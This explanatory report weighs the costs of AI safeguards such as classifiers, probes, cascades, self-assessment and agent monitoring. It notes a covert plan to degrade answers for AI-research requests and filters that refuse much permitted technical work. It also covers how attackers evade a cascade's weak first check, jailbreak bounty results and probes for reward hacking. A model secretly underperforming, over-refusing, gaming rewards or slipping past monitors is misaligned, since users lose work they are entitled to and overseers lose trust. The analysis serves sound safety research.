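# Should the Computing Cost of AI Safeguards Shape the Rules for Deployed Models?

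## What are runtime safeguards, and what do they cost?

A runtime safeguard protects a deployed AI model while people are using it. The most familiar kind is a filter that checks each request and reply. Other protections act earlier, when a developer removes dangerous material from the training data or trains the model to decline certain requests. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research organisation GovAI, places these two earlier protections at the level of the model, and monitoring and access control at the level of deployment. Costs differ between the levels because a developer trains a model once, while a filter on live traffic uses computing power for every request.

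Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to require such a filter. The filter would stop most of the answers in which a popular chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. It would also occasionally refuse a toxicology student's question, and it would make every answer more expensive to produce, though nearly all answers concern topics like recipes, homework and spreadsheets. Whether the extra computing should count against the requirement, and how heavily, depends partly on what kind of cost it is and who pays it. Following one request through the system makes this easier to see.

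### The path of a guarded request

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole prompt, then produces the reply one token at a time. Each token requires another round of calculation, so a long reply takes more computation than a short one. Latency is the time a user waits, either for the first word of the reply or for the complete reply. Most chat services display words as the model produces them, so these two delays can be very different.

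A guarded system first runs the prompt through an input check, usually a classifier, which is a separate and typically smaller model that judges whether a request or reply is harmful. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page on two models the company released in 2026, explains that classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

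A developer needs many examples of harmful and harmless text to train a classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to get them. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, for example). Its model Claude then generates sample prompts and replies of each kind, and the company trains the classifier on those. The classifier scores each text, and the developer picks the threshold at which the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones.

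If the prompt passes, the main model starts writing, and checks can run while it writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such checks. The first, an "exchange classifier", is a separate model that scores new tokens in batches, together with the prompt, because a sentence can look harmless without the question it answers. The second, a probe, is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that model already computes for every token, instead of rereading the text. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score, which takes hardly any extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single spike doesn't cut off an ordinary answer.

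Developers often arrange checks in a cascade, where a check that takes little computing screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that takes more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's models, traces the idea to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on detecting objects in images, in which a layer that took little computing rejected most of the negative examples. In a safeguard, the developer can set the first check to flag generously, because a mistaken flag only triggers a second check and wastes a little computing. A user is wrongly denied an answer only if the final check also makes a mistake.

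Some systems also run an output check on the reply alone. Holding the reply back until this check ends makes the user wait, while showing the words as they are generated requires a check that keeps pace and can cut the reply off mid-sentence.

After a safeguard blocks a request, the system can refuse or fall back to a weaker model. When a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 is blocked, Anthropic by default re-runs it on one of its less capable Opus models and labels the answer with that model's name. Users can turn this off, in which case a block pauses the conversation. Programmers who build on the model have to set up the fallback themselves.

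These stages don't catch everything. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, and some attackers find one by sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* notes that such an attack may become visible only across many requests. So in the last stage, after the model replies, the company keeps logs for a time and automated systems search them for patterns.

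Models increasingly act as agents, running code and using other software, so besides being misused by customers, they can do damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all tool-using inference in the model's public deployment for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the internal system on which the company based this monitoring. Small classifiers inspect the model's activity at every token and escalate anything odd to automated investigators that use more computing. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

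### Five kinds of cost

Computing is the most often quoted cost of runtime safeguards. The developer first pays for the chips and electricity, and chips running classifiers cannot serve other customers at the same time. It may pass the cost on to users through higher prices or tighter usage limits. Sometimes users are charged directly. When a classifier interrupts a Fable reply midway, Anthropic charges for the prompt and the part already shown, plus the replacement answer from Opus at Opus rates. When a classifier stops a request before any output, Anthropic charges only in some categories, including biology. It does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but customers whose harmless biology questions trigger the classifier also pay.

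Latency from safeguards makes users wait. A half-second check before a chat reply is a small nuisance, but an agent that runs the same check at each of 200 steps finishes 100 seconds later.

A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks or downgrades a harmless request. False refusals also burden users, some more than others. Somebody who asks about lab results or symptoms triggers a biology filter far more often than somebody who asks about tax. Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the company blocks because it cannot yet distinguish them precisely enough from harmful ones. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months.

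Lost capability differs from false refusal because it arises even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve a cure or a weapon. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that correctly classifies such a request as dual-use will still keep an honest pharmacologist from using the strongest model. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Patients who might have had a drug sooner also lose out, though they may never have used the product. A developer can reduce this loss by vetting professionals and giving them looser safeguards, as Anthropic does in its Life Sciences Verification Program.

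Reviewing logs means keeping them, which raises a privacy problem because businesses often put other people's secrets into their prompts. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default of at least 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models, with a temporary exemption for some eligible customers. Anthropic says that no employee can read the stored conversations by default, and that a small set of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag. The change affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, but not ordinary consumers, whose data it already kept. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' commitments to the people they serve.

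OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed ways to reduce this loss of privacy, partly by replacing it with a financial cost. OpenAI's system runs automated checks across related requests and shows its staff only the type of problem found. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for the storage.

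The people who bear these burdens are mostly not the people who benefit. Most of the people a nerve agent would kill are neither the developer nor its customers, and they pay very little of the cost of running the filter that protects them.

### Measuring inference overhead

Inference overhead is the extra computing a safeguard needs, as a percentage of the computing the unguarded model uses for the same traffic:

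inference overhead = extra computing for the safeguard ÷ computing of the unguarded model

Take an invented chatbot whose model spends 1,000 units of computing on a typical answer and ten seconds writing it. A classifier that reads the prompt and the reply spends another 100 units. The overhead is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%. If the service holds the answer back until it is complete and then checks it for one second, the user looks at an empty screen for eleven seconds, where the first words would otherwise have appeared almost at once. Now let the classifier run in parallel, on a separate chip, scoring each batch of tokens while the model writes the next. The check ends a fraction of a second after the last word. The overhead is still 10%, but the user will hardly notice a delay. (The drawback is that a few harmful words may reach the screen before a block.)

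A cascade reduces the extra computing. Suppose a probe uses 2 units to check each answer and passes one in twenty to the classifier. The average extra computing drops to 2 + 100 ÷ 20 = 7 units, an overhead of 0.7%. The size of the main model matters just as much. Without the probe, the same 100-unit classifier adds 50% to the computing of a small model that uses only 200 units per answer.

For real systems, these quantities must be estimated. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies from Claude's live traffic, averaged their lengths, and counted the tokens that each classifier would read and write. Most of their classifiers write very few tokens, but one that reasons in words before reaching a verdict writes many more and so takes more compute.

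Published percentages do not always have the same denominator. OpenAI reports its monitoring overhead as a share of the inference it monitors, so if a company monitors half its traffic at 10% overhead, the overhead on all its traffic is 5%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the compute their newer systems use with the compute an older safeguard uses. On that scale, 50% would mean half the compute of the older safeguard, which may be a small fraction of what the model itself uses.

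### Building costs, paperwork and who runs the model

Overhead doesn't include the work of creating a safeguard. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers for two months and offered rewards of up to $15,000. That version refused too many harmless requests and used so much computing that the company thought it might not be practical to deploy. Further development reduced both problems. Spending on research can therefore reduce the computing needed for each request, though some of that spending recurs when a safeguard is updated. The 2026 revision of the biology filter took several weeks of rewriting the rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining.

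Development costs, unlike running costs, can also be spread across requests. Five million dollars of development comes to a tenth of a cent per request for a company with five billion requests, and a dollar per request for a company with five million. Paperwork costs are similar because they barely grow with traffic. For example, OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Preparing such a document takes staff and lawyers, but it doesn't add to the computing needed for each response.

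The company that pays for a safeguard may not be the one that trained the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, separates developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which offer models or applications to the public. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that classifiers and user monitoring may also be relevant to downstream developers who build on someone else's model. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, without the developer's runtime safeguards, so a requirement that binds only the developer's own service does not cover copies run elsewhere.

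### How the law can count a cost

Other branches of safety law differ on how much a recurring cost should matter. A feasibility standard requires as much protection as an industry can technically and economically achieve, without weighing costs against benefits. The regulator considering the nerve-agent filter would therefore ask whether chatbot companies can run it and stay in business. Cost-benefit analysis compares the total costs of a rule with the value of the harm it prevents, usually in money. When nobody knows how likely the harm is, one option is to calculate the break-even risk, the probability of harm at which the safeguard's expected benefit equals its cost. If the filter costs $20 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the break-even risk is 20 million ÷ (0.5 × 10 billion), or 0.4% a year. The regulator then has to judge only whether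 the real risk is higher than that.

Safeguard rules can set outcome standards or input standards. An outcome standard sets a required result, such as a maximum share of test attacks that may succeed, and lets the company choose the method. An input standard requires particular safeguards or a level of spending whatever the result, such as a classifier on every reply or a fixed percentage of computing for safeguards. The choice affects costs because a company that invents a more efficient filter can keep the saving under an outcome standard, but must keep using the same amount of computing under a fixed-percentage rule.

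## How much computing do safeguards add, and is the figure falling?

In February 2025, Anthropic reported that the first version of its main filter, Constitutional Classifiers, added 23.7% to computing use. In January 2026, it reported an overhead of about 1% for the successor. Both systems target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If overhead falls as much for other models and other harms, the complaint that safeguards use too much computing will be much weaker.

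### The 2025 system

The 23.7% figure is for a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, that Anthropic placed around its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company tested them with 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the model with classifiers refused about 19 more than the model without them. Anthropic could not rule out that this increase of 0.38 percentage points was due to chance.

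Unlike generated prompts, the outsiders who attacked Anthropic's early version could adapt, but in more than 3,000 hours none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that draws out detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. In a public demonstration in February 2025, the safeguards held for five days before four people got through all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader showed participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while somebody trying to make a weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory.

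### Four systems side by side

In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared three new designs with their own version of the older system, which used a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to read prompts and an even smaller one to read replies. The first design uses a single Haiku-sized exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. It needs 50% more computing than the older system because a larger classifier now reads every reply. The second is a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the one that screens all traffic is about a third the size of the other. The third, which the team calls production-grade, screens traffic with a probe instead. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on the newer Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight.

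| System | Overhead relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability column comes from tests by paid outsiders, who could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000 depending on the round. Each tried to find one strategy that would work on eight CBRN questions. Language models graded every answer against a list of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answer, and an answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues then divided the number of these vulnerabilities by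 the number of attempts, because some systems were tested much more than others.

The rates rest on very few events: 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts for the last generation, 2 in 226,000 for the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 for the cascade and 1 in 198,000 for the production-grade system. If the production-grade system had been as vulnerable as the last generation, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the test for the two cascades by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks and giving testers practice questions together with the grading lists.

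The results for universal jailbreaks are similar. Testers found four against the last generation, after 27 hours of work on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against either cascade, although experts outside the bounty programme broke the two-stage version with a lot of effort and automated tools. So the evidence that the production-grade system is the most robust of the four is fairly weak. But there is no sign that Anthropic lowered the overhead by weakening protection, and that matters more for the question of how much computing safeguards add.

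Part of the drop in overhead may have come from accepting more refusals. Between the two-stage cascade and the production-grade system, overhead fell by a factor of eight while refusals rose from 36 to 50 per 100,000 queries. On a service with ten million queries a day, that would be 1,400 more refusals daily. The comparison is rough, because the higher figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the company ran the safeguard on live traffic to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and recorded its verdicts without acting on them. But Cunningham and colleagues also noticed that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists are the most likely to notice the change.

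### The arithmetic of a cascade

A short calculation reproduces most of the savings. Call the computing that the larger classifier would need to read all traffic 1. In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier needs a third of that and reads everything, then passes about 10% of traffic to the large one:

total = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating fewer cases would therefore save little. If the small classifier escalated only 5% of traffic, the total would drop to 0.38, a saving of about 12%. A large saving would require the small classifier itself to use less computing.

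The probe does this. If its own computing is close to zero and it escalates 5.5% of traffic, as it did in the shadow deployment, the total is about 0.055. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives a roughly eightfold reduction, which matches what the team measured.

Moving from the single exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade cut computing by a factor of 5.4. A factor of 3 of that came from updating the large classifier and improving the software around it, rather than from the two-stage arrangement. Companies make gains like this whenever they have reason to tune their code, and a first measurement of a research system usually won't include them.

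### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. In the 2026 paper's worked example, the guarded model has 46 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. A probe that reads all of them needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token.

A separate classifier has to run the text through a whole language model, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A small classifier with four billion parameters therefore needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. By the same rule, the guarded model in the example, which has 27 billion parameters, needs about 54 billion. The small classifier would add around 15% to that, and the probe less than 0.001%.

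So small a calculation can work because the guarded model has already processed the text, and the probe only has to read off the result. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), compared probes with separate classifiers of four sizes, which used about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% of the guarded model's computing. The better probes detected requests about biological weapons more reliably than the 2% classifier but less reliably than the 9% one. The team also retrained just the last layer of a copy of the guarded model, reusing the computation from all the layers below, and this did about as well as the 25% classifier with an overhead of around 4%. The 4% figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the true architecture secret.

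The attacks in that comparison came from people who were trying to beat other classifiers and didn't know about the probes. Someone attacking a cascade can try to write a prompt that the weak first check classifies as harmless, so that the strong second check never runs on it. The 1,700 hours of paid attacks on the production-grade system partly tested this, because those attackers faced the actual cascade.

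### From 3.5% to about 1%

To turn the table's 3.5% into inference overhead, multiply it by what the older safeguard added to the model:

3.5% × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims that the new system would add roughly 1% to computing use if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

The multiplication is only a rough check, because the two papers may not have the same baseline. The 23.7% is for classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The "last generation" in the 2026 table is a later implementation around Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its refusal rate was 0.073%, far below the 0.38-point rise reported in 2025. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the company's own table. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how far the later implementation's computing overhead was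 from 23.7%. If it was 15% or 35%, the new figure would be 0.5% or 1.2%, so the conclusion would still hold.

The overhead percentage depends more on which model's computing it is measured against. Opus was Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, whereas the shadow deployment ran on Sonnet. Classifying the same escalated exchanges would take the same amount of computing with either model, so if a smaller model used a third as much computing per answer, an overhead of 1% would become about 3%.

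### Results from other methods

Google DeepMind independently reached a similar overhead, in the low single digits of percent, with a different model and a different, harder kind of request. It built probes to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* estimates that monitoring every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could add up to 100% to the cost. The team instead relied on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and consulted a language model only for scores in between. This cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the inference cost. A fiftieth of a 100% overhead is 2%.

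In the Gemini work, a probe trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. One common design averages over all the tokens, so a dangerous passage in the middle of a long document barely affects the result. Training on long prompts would have fixed this but raised training costs more than tenfold, so the researchers changed the probe to pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead. Google has put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products. The researchers say their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting.

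Another way to save computing is self-assessment, in which the guarded model judges its own conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's version in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each reply, the system appends a short hidden instruction, and Claude briefly reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little computing because the model keeps its intermediate results in memory (the "KV cache") and doesn't have to reread the conversation, as a separate classifier would. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

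凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the method by a Chinese news site, puts the overhead at under 2% of inference on live traffic, for an assessment of about ten tokens. The report also says that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could learn from each block which wording to change. Anthropic therefore runs it silently and groups the flags by customer every night. One mistaken flag per hundred harmless conversations is tolerable when the flag only feeds a nightly count, but using those flags to block answers would mean wrongly refusing twenty times as many requests as the production-grade classifiers do. A company that wanted to stop answers before they reach the user therefore couldn't save computing by simply replacing the classifiers with self-assessment.

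Probes can also detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this behaviour in real time. They should need as little extra computing as the probes in a misuse filter.

Some safeguards hardly use a model. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a guard made of about 200 lines of Python. It searches prompts for patterns of words in ten categories of harm, adds up a risk score from 0 to 4, and replaces the reply with a refusal if the score is high and the reply contains step-by-step instructions. These rules take almost no computing to run. But words are poor evidence of intent, and the code needs exceptions for harmless phrases like "kill a process", which programmers use for stopping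 a program. The guard also puts safety instructions in front of the prompt, and the main model has to process those extra tokens on every request. To limit this, the guard adds the longer instructions only when a rule fires.

### Why the percentages differ so much

Depending on the safeguard's design, checking a conversation can add anywhere from a negligible amount of computing to 100%. Much of this range comes from the classifier's size relative to the model it guards. Among the four classifiers that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested, relative size alone accounts for a fortyfold difference.

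The overhead also depends on the lengths of the prompt and the reply. In most conversations the prompt, including any attached documents and earlier messages, contains far more tokens than the reply. If a user uploads a 100,000-token contract and asks a yes-or-no question, both the model and the classifier use nearly all their computing to read the prompt, and the overhead is close to the ratio of their sizes. If the user asks a short question and the model reasons for 20,000 tokens before writing a brief answer, a classifier that reads only the question and the answer adds almost nothing. Self-assessment adds proportionally more when the reply is short. Ten extra tokens are 2% of a 500-token reply but 20% of a 50-token one, leaving aside the computing needed to read the prompt.

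Monitors that reason before giving a verdict add the most computing. If a monitor as large as the guarded model writes 500 tokens of reasoning about a 500-token answer, it roughly doubles the computing for that answer. If the same monitor is the last stage of a cascade and sees only one exchange in a hundred, it would add about 1% on average.

Agents can push the figure up further. An agent might work through 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, with a monitor that checks the full record after every step. If the monitor starts from the beginning each time, it reads 1,000 tokens after the first step, 2,000 after the second and so on, or about five million tokens in a session that contains 100,000. If it keeps its intermediate results in memory, it reads each token once. The same safeguard can therefore process about fifty times as many tokens, depending entirely on how it is engineered.

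The largest open question about the 1% figure is probably whether it holds for other harms. Anthropic measured it for CBRN weapons, a subject few people ask about, so the probe could escalate anything suspicious without adding much computing. Harmful requests are harder to separate in cybersecurity, where requests for attacks closely resemble requests for defence and, to a lesser degree, ordinary programming, which is a large share of these models' use. If a broader filter had to escalate 30% of traffic instead of 5.5%, the same classifier would add between 4% and 5%. Anthropic now has to cover cybersecurity requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a newsletter article from June 2026, points out that without its safeguards Fable 5 would have the same hacking abilities as Mythos, a model the company declined to release to the general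 public in April. The 1% overhead was measured on a weapons filter for a 2025 model, so it can't simply be applied to Fable 5.

Self-assessment may be able to cover more harms without multiplying the computing required, because a single assessment covers many harms. In one experiment that 凤凰网 describes, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and Claude still caught these kinds of misuse almost as often. But the method depends on a capable model. At the same rate of false alarms, the smallest of four models that Anthropic tested caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. A company that serves a small model has less to gain from self-assessment, and a separate classifier would also add the largest percentage to its computing.

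### What falling prices change

The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen steeply over the past few years, thanks to better chips, better software and smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones. This also lowers the price of running safeguards, but the percentage they add to a model's computing may not fall, because the safeguard and the model run on the same chips.

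Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on computing for its model and another $100,000 on a safety classifier, an overhead of 10%. If the price of computing falls by 90%, the company pays $100,000 for the model and $10,000 for the classifier. The safeguard is now much easier to afford, but the overhead is still 10%.

The percentage can rise without any increase in spending. For example, a company might switch to a model that does the same work with a fifth of the computing, but keep its old classifier. If computing prices stay the same, the overhead rises from 10% to 50%, although the total bill falls by almost three quarters. If the company instead switches to a much larger model, the percentage falls even though the safeguard hasn't improved.

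Cheaper chips would not have lowered Anthropic's 23.7% figure, and most of the reduction came from the probe and the cascade. Improving the same filter further would save little, since eliminating the remaining 1% would save a company that spends $1 million a month on computing about $10,000 a month. Further large savings would have to come from safeguards that still use a lot of computing, such as monitors that reason at length or reread an agent's whole session.

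## What do AI companies give up for safeguards when no rule decides?

An overhead of about 1% is unlikely to stop a company from running a filter, but one of 23.7% may have influenced the decision. Cunningham and colleagues write that the computing overhead and refusal rate of the 2025 classifiers "limited the deployment viability" of that system. They don't separate the effects of the two, and they had a reason to emphasize the old system's faults because they were presenting its replacement. These drawbacks didn't rule out classifiers altogether, since Anthropic had long been running them against a narrow set of bioweapons questions when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026.

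That launch is better evidence of what a company will give up, because Anthropic explained its choices at the time and later measured some of the losses.

### The launch of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to detect three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier detected one of these, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead.

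In cybersecurity, Anthropic made the filter broad by widening its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this margin as much larger than in any earlier Anthropic launch. In a separate post, Anthropic said the classifiers should block requests for ransomware and also for penetration testing, in which a security professional breaks into a client's system with permission. The two kinds of request can look identical, and the classifiers can't check whether anyone gave permission. The classifiers also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic intends ordinary debugging to pass, but the wide margin means some of it is blocked too.

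Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It no longer trusted its older, narrower filter, partly because the new model was much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the new model beat specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any training for the task. That skill is useful for gene therapy and possibly for designing dangerous viruses. The company wanted to release the new model quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

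The safeguards also took up staff time. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

Anthropic did not mention the classifiers' computing use as a reason for any of these choices, although it was short of computing. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscription plans for only two weeks and then charge for it separately until the company had more capacity. A filter that used a quarter as much computing as the model would have taken up chips that paying customers were waiting for, while one that used around 1% would hardly have affected them.

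Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The weapons filter of January 2026 had refused 0.05% of queries. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and the newer classifiers cover more subjects. The 5% also includes requests that Anthropic was right to block. Still, the company seems to have accepted far more refusals in June than it had been willing to earlier.

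### Complaints and corrections

The day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the system switched to the weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

Another restriction caused more anger. Anthropic had planned to make Fable's answers worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Critics pointed out that academics could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Anthropic backed down on the second evening and promised to switch those users to Opus 4.8 openly.

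One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to any concentration of such capabilities in a few hands, arguing that this "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress". Other reactions barely mentioned the restrictions. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable 5 considerably outperformed nearly every other public model he had used.

After the US government intervened in June over a reported way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could do just as well. If so, users got more false refusals in exchange for very little added protection.

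In August the company narrowed its biology filter, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it can look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to search because they often lack the source. Fable 5.1 also blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5, a less capable model with looser safeguards.

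So part of what users gave up in June was temporary. If the 85% reduction holds in ordinary use, a user who triggered the biology filter twenty times a month would now trigger it about three times. A toxicologist would notice much less improvement, because Anthropic blocks professional toxicology on purpose.

Users who get a useless answer notice at once and can complain or leave. People who might die in an attack that a filter would have stopped don't know they are the ones at risk, and they aren't customers who could leave. Customer feedback therefore pushes a company towards looser safeguards much more reliably than towards stricter ones.

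### The capability cost

Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so the gap between their scores is a fairly direct measure of how much capability the safeguards remove. Anthropic ran both on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. In June it used version 2.1, and in September version 4.0, which leans towards science and difficult engineering.

| Test | Mythos (looser safeguards) | Fable (general release) | Less capable Opus model |
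|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, June 2026 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, September 2026 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 52.3% (Opus 5) |

A loss of four or five points is large relative to Fable's lead over the Opus model, which is what Fable's customers pay for. In June the lead was 5.3 points without the general-release safeguards and 1.6 with them, so the safeguards removed about 70% of it. In September they removed about 59%. Each September score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap between Mythos and Fable is about twice the standard error of the difference. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

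The June test also shows how the loss arises. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Suppose those trials had scored Opus's average and the rest Mythos's:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

Fable actually scored 84.3, or 2.6 points less. The tasks that trigger the classifiers may be harder than average, or a model may do badly when it takes over another model's half-finished work. Some of the difference could also be chance. Counting fallbacks and assuming that each lowers the task's score by the average difference between the two models may understate the loss.

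A fallback rate of 20.9% is also more than four times the upper limit that Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. Averages over all users include many people asking about recipes and spreadsheets, but the losses fall mostly on people doing technical work. The cyber classifiers block some technical work entirely, such as recreating a program from its compiled form, so Anthropic published no June score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, which tests this.

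The company deliberately removed the new model's advantage in offensive cybersecurity. It estimates that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers triggered consistently throughout its cyber tests and Opus handled the tasks instead. If the guarded model improves while the fallback stays the same, the user loses more capability with each fallback, even if the filter makes no mistakes.

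Almost all these figures come from Anthropic, which chose the tests and ran most of them. The public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard provides some outside confirmation, listing Fable 5 at 44.5%, close to the 42.0% that Anthropic measured. But nobody outside the company can count false refusals in live traffic, because that requires access to customers' conversations.

### Delay

Delay, like computing expense and refusals, might drive customers away. Companies have long worried about it, and the best-known evidence comes from search engines and online shops in the 2000s. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (2009), by Jake Brutlag of Google, reports experiments that slowed the results page by 100 to 400 milliseconds for randomly chosen users, who then made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches. Those who had the longest delay still searched slightly less for weeks after the page returned to normal speed.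 Microsoft's search engine Bing found in the same period that a two-second delay reduced revenue per user by about 4%. A more famous figure, that every 100 milliseconds of delay cost Amazon 1% of its sales, comes from a former employee's talk and has no published data behind it.

These results probably overstate the effect of a safety check on an AI product. Search users notice a delay because answers normally arrive almost at once, and they can easily switch to a rival. Users of AI models often choose to wait, for instance by picking a setting in which the model reasons for longer. On FrontierSWE, a test of very long engineering tasks, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each task, so nobody would notice if safety checks added 100 seconds. Delay matters more in voice conversations and in tools that complete a programmer's line of code, where a company has a commercial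 reason to choose a fast check over an accurate one.

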